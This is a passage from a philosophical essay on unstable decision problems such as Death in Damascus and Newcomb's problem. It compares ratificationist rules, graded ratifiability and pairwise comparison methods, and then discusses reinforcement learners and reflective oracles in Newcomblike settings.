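But the case is only partly like Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever the predictor expected. Going to Homs is better only if Dionysos predicted Homs, and is worse by 9 or 10 if he predicted either of the other cities. The defence therefore needs its second premise, which depends on the first. If a rational man may go to Aleppo, Dionysos could know that he is rational and still have predicted Aleppo, and then there is no gas. A two-boxer can therefore consistently refuse to go to Homs, though she must accept that a rational person may choose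 an option while expecting another to be slightly better.

Gallow also rejects the requirement of ratifiability. In his comment on Schwarz's post, he compares how much better each choice would make things than its alternatives, rather than comparing −1 with −20. If the man goes to Aleppo or Damascus, he will think he has done 9 units better than he would have in Homs. If he goes to Homs, he will think he has done only 5 units better than he would have in either of the others, so Gallow advises against Homs. If dying from the gas were worth −30 instead of −25, the 5 would become 10 and Gallow would recommend Homs, even though the man would still expect −20 there and only −1 in Aleppo or Damascus.

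## Rules for problems without an equilibrium

A causal decision theorist who refuses to send the man to Homs needs a rule that sometimes permits an unratifiable option. Philosophers have proposed several such rules, and two versions of Death in Damascus show how they differ.

In the indecision case, Schwarz's version, Death predicts decisions with 60% accuracy and always foresees where indecision will lead. Deciding on either city is worth −6 to the man, and the other city is then worth −4. Remaining undecided is worth −10. It seems that he should decide on a city, and that it doesn't matter which.

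The friends case comes from *Tournament Decision Theory*, which Podgorski published in 2022. The man now starts in Aleppo, where his friends live, and he would rather die among them than alone after a hard journey to Damascus:

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 |

Death almost always predicts correctly where the man will be. If the man decides to stay, he expects about 100 from staying and 1,000 from leaving. If he decides to leave, he expects about 0 from leaving and 1,100 from staying. Neither option is ratifiable, but staying seems clearly better, since Death will probably find him either way and he then gets about 100 more by staying.

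### Permitting nothing, or everything

Principled ratificationism holds that choosing an unratifiable option is never rational. In both cases it counts everything the man could do as irrational, so it does not single out indecision as the worst choice. This goes further than Harper, who was willing to accept a theory that gives no answer in such cases.

Gallow uses another example to argue against verdicts of this kind. God asks someone to name a whole number and then gives her that many days in heaven. Every number is worse than some other number, yet it seems wrong to conclude that she may not name any. In Gallow's words, "Everyone's sin is no one's sin". This applies well to the two cities, which are open to exactly the same objection, but less well to indecision, which is open to a larger one. An undecided man would gain 5 by going straight to a city, while a man who has decided on one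 city would gain only 2 by switching to the other.

Someone could instead hold that it is indeterminate what the man may do, so that going to Aleppo is neither determinately permitted nor determinately forbidden. This is plausible for the choice between the cities. But if it also applies to indecision, the theory does not determinately forbid an option that means certain death. To forbid it, the theory needs a further rule that treats indecision differently from going to either city.

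The opposite response is to permit everything when nothing is ratifiable. *Tournament Decision Theory* describes a rule of this kind, on which an option is permissible in either of two situations:

- it is ratifiable and has the highest causal expected utility by the agent's initial credences
- no option in the problem is ratifiable

This rule permits going to either city in the indecision case, but it also permits staying undecided if that counts as an option. In the friends case, it permits the man to go to Damascus and die there alone.

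The rule is meant to avoid dilemmas, but as worded it sometimes fails to. Rabinowicz's traveller wants to meet someone who thinks as he does. His only ratifiable option is to go straight on, but going right has the highest expected utility by his initial credences. No option meets both parts of the first condition, and the second condition fails because going straight on is ratifiable, so the rule permits nothing. Harper's wording avoids this by comparing only the ratifiable options with one another.

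Principled ratificationism does have an advantage unrelated to Death. Suppose an agent can look at some free evidence before she chooses, and her decision to look is itself evidence about the world. Her present credences may lead her to expect that looking would mislead her, and ordinary causal decision theory can then forbid it. But if she supposes that she looks, her credences take into account what her looking indicates, and given those credences she can't expect more information to make her next choice worse. Looking is therefore always ratifiable, under plausible assumptions about how she revises her beliefs.

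### Falling back on present expected utility

Skyrms thinks a deliberator who foresees that her problem has no ratifiable option "may as well forget about ratifiability" and choose the option with the highest expected utility by her current credences, even though she expects to regret it. He credits this advice to Rabinowicz. Combined with Harper's rule for problems that do have ratifiable options, this advice always permits at least one option when there are finitely many options with finite payoffs.

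In the indecision case, let a be the man's credence that he will decide on Aleppo, and suppose he gives no credence to remaining undecided. Then:

- U(Aleppo) = −4 − 2a
- U(Damascus) = −6 + 2a

If a is 0.5, each city is worth −5 and he may choose either. Indecision is worth −10, so the rule forbids it. If a is 0.75, Aleppo is worth −5.5 and Damascus −4.5, so the rule requires him to stay in Damascus, even though he thought he probably would not.

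This is harmless when the two cities are equally good, but in the friends case the rule requires the man to leave Aleppo whenever he is more than 55% confident that he will stay. A man who loves his home city and is 90% sure of staying calculates that leaving is worth 900 and staying only 200, so he must go to Damascus, where he will almost certainly die alone.

The rule also never recommends paying for a coin toss that Death cannot predict. Suppose surviving is worth 1,000, dying is worth nothing and the toss costs 1. Paying for the toss then has an expected utility of 499. But the expected utilities of the two cities always add up to 1,000, so at least one of them is 500 or more.

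It is also unclear which credences count as current. Gallow, commenting on Schwarz's post, describes orthodox causal decision theory as the view that an option is permissible at a time if and only if it maximises expected utility at that time. Schwarz replies that permissibility matters only at the time of choice, at the end of deliberation. But by then the man has settled on a city and the other one looks better, so a rule that uses his credences at that point again leaves him with no permissible option. To avoid this, the rule has to use his credences from before he settles, and Schwarz sees no reason to favour those. Using them could permit him to do something he knows at the time to be worse than an alternative.

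Halpern and Joyce deny that later regret makes a choice wrong, so they don't treat maximising causal expected utility as a fallback. In the friends case, Joyce requires the man to use all free evidence before choosing. This brings him to 55% confidence that he will stay, at which point both options are worth 550 and Joyce permits either. Joyce's version therefore no longer requires him to go to Damascus, but it doesn't recommend that he stay with his friends.

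### Ranking the options that fail

Andy Egan, who devised Murder Lesion, considered a two-stage rule called lexical ratificationism:

1. If any options are ratifiable, choose the one with the highest evidential expected value among them.
2. If none is ratifiable, choose the option with the highest evidential expected value overall.

This rule also permits at least one option in every finite problem, and it does not depend on how confident the agent is of each choice. In the indecision case, V is −6 for each city and −10 for indecision, so the man may choose either city but may not remain undecided. In the friends case, V is about 100 for staying and about 0 for leaving, so he must stay. Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths, must refrain, because V is 0.95 × (−100) + 0.05 × 10 = −94.5 for pressing and at least zero for refraining. The rule also recommends paying for the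 unpredictable coin toss.

Anil Gupta found a case that convinced Egan to reject the rule. A person can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. Because of how certain lesions are distributed, cigar smokers would usually be better off with cigarettes, and cigarette smokers would usually be better off with cigars. Both kinds of smoker would usually be worse off not smoking. Non-smokers are usually best off not smoking. Not smoking is therefore the only ratifiable option, and the rule requires it even of someone who is nearly sure that he has one of the smokers' lesions. Egan concluded that cases like this refute every form of ratificationism.

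Dionysos in Damascus has the same structure, and lexical ratificationism requires the man to go to Homs. Without Homs, the rule would permit either of the other cities, so adding an option that he has every reason to dislike makes both of them impermissible. The fallback on present expected utility has the same defect, since it applies only when nothing is ratifiable.

In 2011 Johan Gustafsson developed a revised ratificationism to give the intuitive answers in Egan's and Gupta's cases. A simpler repair is to readmit any unratifiable option whose V is at least as high as that of every ratifiable option, and then choose the option with the highest V from this longer list. This handles Gupta's case, but the repaired rule always agrees with evidential decision theory, so it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. They agree because the option with the highest V overall is always on the list: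 either it is ratifiable, or no ratifiable option has a higher V and it is readmitted.

Egan's original rule requires two-boxing, but its second stage counts benefits that the agent cannot affect. Suppose Death always predicts correctly, and a rich relative has given the man's family a gift worth 100 if Death predicted Aleppo. The man's choice does not affect the gift. V is then 90 for Aleppo and −10 for Damascus, so the rule requires him to go to Aleppo, even though staying in Damascus would not reduce the gift. Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning in Newcomb's problem, and the same objection applies here.

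### Discounting reasons that lead in a circle

Another approach weakens the equilibrium condition until some option always meets it. Paul Weirich's book *Equilibrium and Rationality* (1998) discounts incentives to switch that would only lead to more switching. The man who has decided on Aleppo has a reason to switch to Damascus, but if he switched, he would have an equally good reason to switch back.

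One simple rule permits an option if a path of best responses that starts from it eventually returns to it. The path goes from the option to the best response to it, then to the best response to that, and so on, with ties broken in a fixed order. A ratifiable option passes immediately, provided that the path stays at an option whenever that option is tied for the best response to itself.

In the indecision case, the path from Aleppo goes to Damascus and back, so the rule permits both cities. The path from indecision goes to one of the cities and then alternates between the two. It never returns to indecision, so the rule forbids remaining undecided.

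Every finite problem has at least one option that passes. A path through finitely many options must eventually return to one it has already visited, and from then on it repeats the same loop. Every option in that loop passes.

The condition can be met in every problem because it ignores the size of an incentive. In the friends case, staying and leaving form a loop, so the rule permits both. In Dionysos in Damascus, Aleppo and Damascus form one loop, and Homs forms another by itself because it is the best response to itself. The rule therefore permits going to any of the three cities and doesn't require going to Homs.

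### Choosing a group before an option

Schwarz tentatively suggests evaluating groups of options as well as single ones. He takes the expected utility of a group to be the average of the expected utilities of its members. A group is ratifiable if nothing outside it looks better on the supposition that the agent will choose something from it. His procedure is then:

1. Find all the ratifiable groups, including groups with one member and the group of all the options.
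2. Select the best of these groups and forbid everything outside it.
3. If a state of indecision between the remaining options is stable, that state is the answer. Otherwise, any of the remaining options is permissible.

In the Dionysos in Damascus case, suppose the man will go to Aleppo or Damascus with equal probability. Each city is then worth −0.5, so the group is too, while Homs is worth −10. The group is therefore ratifiable, and it is far better than Homs alone, which is worth −20. Since indecision between the two cities is unstable, the procedure permits either city and forbids Homs.

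It also gives the intuitive answer in the indecision case. The only ratifiable group there contains both cities, and indecision between them is unstable, so the man may decide on either. In the friends case, it never simply recommends staying. It recommends being undecided if Death can't foresee how indecision will turn out, and permits either city if Death can.

The procedure always gives an answer in finite problems, because the group of all the options has nothing outside it and is therefore always ratifiable. This also makes the procedure fail in Newcomb's problem. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, two-boxing alone is worth $101,000 on the supposition that the agent chooses it. If she is equally likely to take one box or two, her credence that the million is there is 1/2, so one box is worth $500,000, two boxes $501,000 and the group of both options $500,500. The group of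 both is therefore the best one. Indecision between its members is unstable because two-boxing is better, so the third step permits either option, including one-boxing.

Schwarz could avoid this by considering only ratifiable groups that contain no smaller ratifiable group. In Newcomb's problem, this leaves only two-boxing. In Dionysos in Damascus, it leaves Homs and the group of the other two cities, as before. At least one such group always exists, since a ratifiable group with the fewest members cannot contain a smaller one.

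The revised procedure still compares groups by values that apply under different predictions. In the earlier problem, a predictor gives the agent $1,000,000 if it expected option 1, whatever she then does. Both options are ratifiable by themselves, and the procedure selects option 1 because of money that her choice cannot affect. Comparing the groups by the agent's present credences would avoid this mistake, but the procedure would then require the man to go to Homs if he were more than about 66% confident that Dionysos had predicted Homs and thought the other two predictions equally likely.

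### Giving each option a score

Ratifiability is a test that every option may fail. David Barnett and Gallow instead measure how badly an option fails it, an approach that philosophers call graded ratifiability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the score of option A in a choice between A and B is:

U(A | A) − U(B | A)

Gallow uses "improvement news" for how much better than B the agent expects A to be, on the supposition that she chooses A. A rational agent prefers the option that gives her more improvement news.

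An option is ratifiable when its score is zero or more. If both options score below zero, neither is ratifiable, but one can still score higher than the other. In the indecision case, each city scores −6 − (−4) = −2 against the other, so the man may choose either. In the friends case, staying scores about 100 − 1,000 = −900 and leaving about 0 − 1,100 = −1,100, so he should stay.

Benefits that do not depend on the choice do not affect the score. If the man's family receives a gift worth 100 because Death predicted Aleppo, the gift adds 100 to both terms in the score for Aleppo and cancels out. In Newcomb's problem, the million cancels out in the same way, so two-boxing scores 1,000 and one-boxing scores −1,000.

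There is a close connection between this score and ordinary causal expected utility. A has the higher score when:

U(A | A) − U(B | A) > U(B | B) − U(A | B)

Moving the terms around gives:

U(A | A) + U(A | B) > U(B | A) + U(B | B)

Dividing both sides by 2 gives the causal expected utilities of A (left) and B (right) for an agent with a credence of 1/2 in choosing each. So with two options, graded ratifiability gives the same advice as ordinary causal decision theory would give this agent. In the friends case, for example, staying is worth 600 to her and leaving is worth 500. The advice doesn't depend on an agent's actual credences in her options, because the score always uses the same credences.

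If there are finitely many options and each has a single finite score, at least one option must have the highest score. The agent can find one by comparing two options, keeping the one with the higher score, and comparing that with the next until she has considered them all. No option she discarded can score higher than the one she ends up with, because if x scores at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x scores at least as high as z. This argument doesn't require continuity, randomising or a fixed-point theorem. It fails for the person who can ask for any number of days in heaven only because she has infinitely many options.

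### Benchmarks for three or more options

With three options, there is no longer a single alternative to compare each one with. Ralph Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, sets out to handle Egan's cases while staying as close as possible to causal decision theory. His theory compares each payoff with a benchmark for the state in which it occurs:

score of A = Σ P(K | A) × (u(A, K) − b(K))

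Here b(K) is the benchmark for state K. If b(K) is the average payoff of all the options in that state and there are only two options, the score is half of Barnett's, so the two theories agree.

If indecision counts as a third option in the indecision case and is worth −10 wherever Death is, the benchmark is about −6.7 in both states. Each city then scores about 0.7 and indecision scores about −3.3, so the man should decide on a city.

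Every option has a single score, so the rule always permits something, but adding a duplicate of an existing option can reverse its advice. In Dionysos in Damascus, the benchmark is about −3.7 if Dionysos predicted Aleppo or Damascus and about −23.3 if he predicted Homs. Aleppo and Damascus each score −1 + 3.7 = 2.7 and Homs scores −20 + 23.3 = 3.3, so the rule permits only Homs. Now suppose a second road to Homs opens, exactly as good as the first, and nothing else changes. The benchmarks become −5.25 and −22.5. Aleppo and Damascus then each score 4.25 and each road to Homs scores 2.5, so the rule permits Aleppo and Damascus but not Homs.

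Duplicate options therefore cause the same problem for the average benchmark as for a rule that gives every option an equal starting credence. A more selective benchmark might remove the problem, but then the theory needs a principle for deciding which options to include.

### Comparing options in pairs

Barnett compares options two at a time instead of using benchmarks. He holds that an agent should prefer A to B whenever she would prefer A if they were the only options. Gallow writes the difference between the two options' scores as N(A, B), which is positive when A is preferable.

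In Dionysos in Damascus, Aleppo scores −1 − (−10) = 9 against Homs, and Homs scores −20 − (−25) = 5 against Aleppo. Both figures appear in Gallow's comment on Schwarz's post. So N(Aleppo, Homs) = 9 − 5 = 4, and Aleppo is preferable to Homs. The same figures apply to Damascus and Homs, and N(Aleppo, Damascus) = −1 − (−1) = 0. The man should therefore be indifferent between Aleppo and Damascus and prefer both to Homs, however many roads lead to each city.

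Once Gallow changes the payoff for dying from the gas to −30, N(Aleppo, Homs) is 9 − 10 = −1, so Homs is preferable. A two-boxer has some reason to accept this, because 9 and 10 measure how much the man's choice would improve matters, while the gas depends only on the prediction. But this also means that changing one payoff is enough for the rule to yield the conclusion Schwarz found hard to accept, that the man must choose torture to avoid a gas he would have been sure was absent if he had decided on Aleppo.

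Pairwise comparisons do not always give each option a single score, so the argument that a highest score exists no longer applies. Gallow gives an example with three boxes, P, Q and R, and a predictor who is right 80% of the time and makes each possible mistake 10% of the time:

| | Predictor expected P | Predictor expected Q | Predictor expected R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose P | $0 | $150 | $0 |
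| Choose Q | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Choose R | $50 | $0 | $0 |

None of the boxes is ratifiable. If the agent supposes that she chooses P, for example, she expects $15 from P and $40 from R. Comparing the boxes in pairs gives:

- N(P, Q) = 115
- N(Q, R) = 80
- N(R, P) = 15

She should therefore prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. Barnett recognises that his theory leads to such cycles. A rule that permits an option only if the agent prefers no other to it permits none of these boxes. The original problem was that every choice gave her a reason to wish for another, and it returns here in a different form because every option loses to another in a direct comparison.

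Gallow removes the cycle with a method that Nicolaus Tideman devised for elections. The agent lists her pairwise preferences from the strongest to the weakest and works down the list, crossing out any that would complete a cycle with those above it. Here she keeps the preferences for P over Q and Q over R and crosses out the one for R over P, so she should choose P.

Some preferences may be equally strong. If each prize in the example is $100, all three values of N are 70, and the result depends on which preference comes last. Gallow considers every consistent ordering of the ties and permits any option that is on top in at least one of them, so the agent may choose any of the three boxes. The preferences that remain never form a cycle, so with finitely many options at least one is always on top.

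In the indecision case, N is 0 for either city against the other. If indecision is an option worth −10 in both states, N is 9 for each city against indecision, because a man who has decided on a city expects to do 4 better than if he were undecided, and an undecided man expects to do 5 worse than if he went straight to a city. Gallow's rule therefore permits either city and forbids indecision.

*Tournament Decision Theory* also has options compete in pairs, and their overall results determine the winner. The simplest tournament awards a point for each win and half a point for each draw. Some option always has the most points, and with prizes of $100 the three boxes tie on one point each. But if a fourth box is added that is an exact copy of Q, P beats both copies and gets 2 points, each copy of Q gets 1.5, and R still gets 1, so P becomes the only permissible choice. Gallow proves that under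 his own rule, adding or removing a copy of an option never changes whether the agent may choose any of the others.

His rule is still sensitive to new options that are not copies. In the version with unequal prizes, if only P and R are available and the agent's credences given each are the same, she should choose R, because N(R, P) is 15. When Q becomes available, she should choose P instead, although she doesn't want Q. Someone selling her boxes could change her choice between two of them by offering a third.

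Causal decision theory without a ratifiability requirement can have this defect too. In another of Gallow's examples, box C always contains $40, and a predictor who is right 80% of the time tries to frustrate anyone who chooses A or B. If it expected A, it put $100 in B, and if it expected B, it put $100 in A. If it expected C, it put $40 in both. Suppose the agent starts with equal credences in her available options. When she can choose only between A and C, she values A at $28 and takes C. Likewise, she takes C when the choice is between B and C. But when all three are available, A and B are each worth about $46.67, so she rejects C. Gallow's rule always ranks an option first if it would win every pairwise comparison, so here it recommends C, which beats A and B by 24 each.

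### Forbidding the best and permitting the dominated

These scores always give an answer, but they can permit an option that is worse than another in every state. In a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, an agent points to a black box or a white box and receives its contents. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expected her not to point to and left the other empty. The predictor is always correct if she points with her left hand, but for a small fee, say $1, she can point with her right hand, and then it is correct only half the time.

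Wherever the money is, an agent gets $1 more by pointing to a box with her left hand than by pointing to the same box with her right. Yet people who use their left hand get nothing, and those who use their right hand get $49 on average. Gallow's rule recommends the right hand. Her preference for pointing to a given box with her left hand rather than her right has a strength of only 2, while her preference for pointing to one box with her right hand rather than the other with her left has a strength of 98. These preferences form a cycle, so she drops a weaker one.

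Gallow agrees with this advice and thinks the case counts against the principle that an option that is better in every state is always preferable. But the simplest argument for two-boxing relies on that principle. Gallow can still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because no cycle arises with two options, but he can't use the principle to defend the recommendation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more general argument by Gallow (2024) that any decision theory that removes instability also rejects the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, an agent should already prefer one option to another if she would prefer it after learning that something was true and would also prefer it after learning that it was false. In the example, she would prefer to point to the black box with her left hand rather than her right, whichever box she learned the money was in.

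In *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, Spencer (2023) objects that graded ratifiability conflicts with the platitude that it is always permissible to choose an option one knows to be best. Such a conflict can arise in the problem with $10 in one box or $20 in the other, if the predictor is never wrong. The left box scores 10, because an agent who chooses it expects $10 there and nothing in the other box, and the right box scores 20. Graded ratifiability therefore requires her to open the right box. But if she is certain that she is about to open the left one, she knows that it contains $10 and that the right one is empty, so the rule forbids the option she knows to be best.

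A defender of graded ratifiability can reply that the agent was free to open the right box, and would have found $20 if she had been going to open it. Two-boxers can't comfortably give this reply, because they reject the corresponding argument that an agent who takes only one box would find a million dollars. Rhys Borchert and Spencer argued in 2024 that the difficulty extends well beyond this score, and that solutions to unstable decisions are generally hard to reconcile with two-boxing.

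## Agents that learn or compute their own equilibrium

The rules for problems without an equilibrium assume an agent who already knows her payoffs and what her choices indicate. A computer program that learns by trial and error starts without this information and gradually favours actions that have given good results. If its behaviour settles, that behaviour is usually ratifiable, even though nobody programmed it to look for ratifiable choices.

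### Rewards that depend on the policy

Reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn from rewards. A policy gives the probability that a program takes each action in each situation. In the standard model, rewards depend on the situation and the action but not on the policy. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) allow rewards to depend on the policy as well.

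They give the example of a self-driving car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, without other drivers being able to tell which kind of day it is. Careful driving might do well in this trial, because it prevents accidents and adds only a little time to each trip. But if many such cars are on the road and everyone knows they are always careful, other drivers will cut them off, and trips will take much longer. The reward for careful driving therefore depends on how likely the car is to drive carefully.

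Their version of Newcomb's problem works in the same way. The predictor knows the program's policy and fills the opaque box with probability p, where p is the probability that the program takes one box. The opaque box contains 10 if it is full, and the other box contains 5. The expected rewards are:

- one box: 10p
- two boxes: 10p + 5

For any probability p of taking one box, taking two boxes gives a reward 5 higher than taking one. But the policy's average reward is p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p, which is highest when the program always takes one box.

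Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it might take has the highest expected reward under that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing qualifies. Jeffrey had to argue that a decision can be separated from the act that follows it, but this model already separates them, since the policy is the decision and the action drawn from it is the act.

### Why a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy

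The programs they study keep an estimate of the expected reward of each action. An ε-greedy program takes the action with the highest estimate, except that it tries something else with a small probability ε. A softmax program gives every action some probability:

π(a) = exp(Q(a) / T) / Σ exp(Q(b) / T)

Here Q(a) is the estimate for action a, the sum runs over all the actions b, and T is a positive number called the temperature. At a high temperature, the program chooses almost evenly among the actions. As the temperature falls, it increasingly favours the action with the highest estimate. With two actions, one is twice as likely as the other when its estimate is about 0.69T higher. A program can therefore keep mixing at a low temperature only if its estimates are nearly equal.

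Suppose a softmax program settled on one-boxing but still took both boxes from time to time. It would get 15 from two boxes and 10 from one, and its estimates would come to reflect this. As its temperature fell, it would take both boxes nearly every time, so it can't have settled on one-boxing. The same argument rules out any policy that keeps giving probability to an action that isn't the best one under that policy. If the program settles at all, it settles on two-boxing and earns 5, instead of the 10 it would earn by one-boxing.

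Bell and colleagues prove this for any program that meets two conditions. In the limit, the program must take only actions with the highest estimates, and its estimates must become accurate if its policy settles. Three standard methods of updating the estimates meet the second condition when rewards change continuously with the policy, as long as the program keeps trying every action and adjusts its estimates at a suitable rate.

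If a program stops exploring, the actions it still takes must be equally good, but an action it has given up on may be better. Bell and colleagues call such policies weakly ratifiable. Every policy that always takes the same action is weakly ratifiable, including one-boxing. A program that gave up on two-boxing early, after some misleading results, could therefore go on earning twice as much as one that explored thoroughly.

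An agent that settles on a ratifiable policy can do much worse than one that follows the best policy. In another of their examples, the first of two actions always gives a reward 1 higher than the second, but 100 × (p − 1/2)² is subtracted from both rewards, where p is the probability of taking the first action. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time and gets an average reward of about 0.5. This policy is not even weakly ratifiable, because the first action is always better by 1. A program that keeps exploring can settle only on always taking the first action, which gives a reward of −24.

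These results describe what learners do, so they are not an argument that a rational choice must be ratifiable. The best policy is ratifiable in Death in Damascus but not in Newcomb's problem.

If rewards are continuous in the policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists. Bell and colleagues prove this with Kakutani's theorem, as Halpern did, but with a weaker assumption about evidence. Halpern required the agent's credences given a mix to be the average of her credences given its parts. Continuity allows the credences to vary nonlinearly with the mix, as long as they do not jump. The theorem still does not cover the threshold predictor, who sends Death to Aleppo if the man is at least 50% likely to go there. Bell and colleagues expect such jumps to be uncommon in practice, because a predictor may only be able to estimate a policy by sampling actions from it. Death would then go to Aleppo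 if most of the samples did, and the probability of that changes smoothly with the policy.

Their definition also differs from Halpern's in how it treats a fee for randomising. When the device for choosing between the red and blue boxes cost $10, Halpern's agent could not ratify using it, because she could save the fee by opening a box directly. A learner instead compares the actions its policy might produce. If it pays $10 whenever its policy is mixed, the fee is the same whichever box it opens, so each box is worth $490 under an even mix and the even mix is ratifiable.

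### Learners that never settle

An ε-greedy program that keeps exploring can't settle on a policy in Death in Damascus, because the only ratifiable policy is an even mix and the program always gives nearly all its probability to one city. A softmax program can choose the two cities with equal probability, so Bell and colleagues tested whether it learns to do so.

This version of Death in Damascus makes Death less harmful in Aleppo, so that the right mix differs from the even mix a softmax program starts with. The reward for surviving is still 10, while the reward for meeting Death is 0 in Damascus and 5 in Aleppo. If q is the probability of going to Aleppo, the expected rewards are 10 − 5q for Aleppo and 10q for Damascus. These are equal when q is 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an expected reward of about 6.67.

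In the experiment, the temperature after n rounds was n to the power −α, so a higher α meant faster cooling. The experiment consisted of 20,000 runs for each of several values of α, and 510,000 runs for each of some more closely spaced values between 0.5 and 0.55, where the curve of success rates had a kink. A run counted as a success if the program's estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. This test is indirect but sensible, because a program that always goes to Aleppo earns only 5 there. The program reliably succeeded if cooling was slow enough. With fast cooling, a program can stop trying Damascus while its estimate for Damascus is still too low, which leaves it with a policy that is only weakly ratifiable.

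Slow cooling is not always enough, as Bell and colleagues show with the Repellor Problem, which has three actions arranged in a circle. The expected reward of each action includes the probability of the next action in the circle. When all three probabilities are above 1/4, each action also gets a bonus proportional to its own probability. The only ratifiable policy is to take each action with probability 1/3.

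Near that policy, the bonus pushes the program away from it. If the program's probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the expected rewards are about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92, so it learns to favour the first action even more. Farther from the policy, the bonus disappears. When the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the expected rewards are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the program shifts towards the third action, and after that towards the second.

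Bell and colleagues prove that, in this problem, a softmax program with a falling temperature has probability zero of settling on a policy if it explores forever and updates all its estimates at the same rate. This holds even though a ratifiable policy exists and the rewards are continuous.

Bell and colleagues give a more natural example, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The opponent plays each move with the same probabilities as the program, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The game has the same structure as the three boxes in a circle, where even continuous deliberation moved away from equilibrium. They conjecture, but do not prove, that slowly cooling softmax programs do not settle in this game. Their evidence is a graph of five runs in which the probability of playing rock keeps changing.

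A program whose policy never settles might still take each action a steady share of the time. For problems with a single repeated choice, Bell and colleagues prove some limits on these shares for programs like ε-greedy, which nearly always take the action with the highest estimated value. For example, all actions with a lasting share must give the same reward when the program takes them with certainty. In the version where Death is less harmful in Aleppo, always going there gives a reward of 5 and always staying in Damascus gives 0. Such a program therefore can't choose Aleppo two thirds of the time and Damascus one third in the long run, although that is the ratifiable mix.

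A program can choose each action in the equilibrium proportions over time and still do badly. In the original Death in Damascus, suppose an ε-greedy program spends half its time in each city. In any given round it is almost certain to choose a particular city, and Death knows which, so its average reward is close to 0. A program that mixes evenly in every round averages 5.

The share of each move may not settle either. In five runs of loss-averse rock-paper-scissors with ε at 0.01, the program played one move for a long stretch and then switched to another, and the stretches kept getting longer. Bell and colleagues believe that no steady shares exist for ε-greedy programs in this game, but they have not proved it.

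### An oracle that answers questions about itself

A learner discovers how its environment responds by trying things. An agent that knows the environment's full program could try to work out the response in advance, but this is difficult if the environment contains a predictor that is trying to work out what the agent will do. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the problem with a game of matching pennies between two programs that can read each other's code. If each runs the other to predict its choice, neither ever finishes. Even if each could predict the other's definite choice, one of them would always have a reason to choose differently.

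Their solution is an imaginary device, called an oracle, that programs can consult in a single step. A program gives it another program M, which returns 0 or 1, and a fraction p. The oracle's answer indicates whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p:

- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If it is below p, the oracle answers 0.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities.

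The program M may query the same oracle, including about itself. An oracle is reflective if its answers are correct for all such programs.

The oracle can avoid contradictions by answering randomly. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always return 0, and if the oracle always answered 0, the program would always return 1, so either answer would be wrong. But the oracle is allowed to answer randomly when the probability is exactly at the threshold, and if it answers 1 half the time, the program returns 1 half the time. With a threshold of 0.3, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7.

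Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists by treating it as a fixed point. The oracle's answers determine how the programs behave, which in turn determines which answers are correct. At the threshold, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability. This fills the gap where the correct answer would otherwise jump from 0 to 1, as the vertical line did in the drawing for the red and blue boxes. The proof can then use the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which is needed because there are infinitely many possible questions.

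An agent can use the oracle to maximise causal expected utility. Say that surviving is worth 1 to the man in Damascus and dying is worth 0, and that Death makes his prediction by running the man's decision program separately. Let x be the probability that this program outputs Aleppo. Going to Aleppo is then worth 1 − x and staying in Damascus is worth x. The man's program proceeds as follows:

1. It constructs a second program that returns 1 with probability (U(Aleppo) − U(Damascus) + 1) / 2, which here is 1 − x. This is above 1/2 exactly when Aleppo is better.
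2. It asks the oracle whether the second program returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2.
3. It outputs Aleppo if the answer is 1 and Damascus if the answer is 0.

If the oracle always answered 1, x would be 1 and the second program would never return 1, so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered 0, x would be 0 and the second program would always return 1, so the answer would again be wrong. The only reflective oracle answers 1 half the time, which makes x equal to 1/2. The oracle's random answer lets the man randomise evenly without a coin.

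Fallenstein and colleagues prove that when several such agents play a game, the agents play a Nash equilibrium, and note that this resembles the requirement that a choice ratify itself. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. So if a game has several equilibria, the agents' behaviour depends on which oracle they have, and the definition of a reflective oracle does not determine which one that is.

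In *When wishful thinking works*, AlexMennen (2018) suggests a way to choose among beliefs that affect whether they are true, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant. Several sets of such beliefs may each be correct once an agent adopts them, so she may as well adopt the set with the highest expected utility. His example is a placebo that works only on people who believe it will. A patient who believes it will cure her is right, and so is one who believes it won't, but only the first gets better. Against the Nice Demon, an agent using this method picks the option worth 2.

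AlexMennen also considers cases where a small change in beliefs can make their effects jump. He fills in the jump so that Kakutani's theorem applies, then adds to the resulting beliefs a small random error that the agent doesn't know. This would help the man facing the threshold predictor only if his own probability actually varied slightly around 1/2, so that Death would sometimes be in one city and sometimes in the other.

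### What the oracle costs

No ordinary computer program can replace a reflective oracle. If one could compute the oracle's probability of answering 1, another program could compute that probability for a question about itself and then output the opposite of the more likely answer. That program would have a definite output, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer, which would be wrong. Consulting the oracle does not cause this problem, because the program receives only a random answer, not the probability behind it.

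*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that a program can approximate the answers of some reflective oracle. The program produces a series of estimates that converge on the oracle's probabilities, but it can't in general compute how close its current estimate is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this result to programs with more than two possible outputs.

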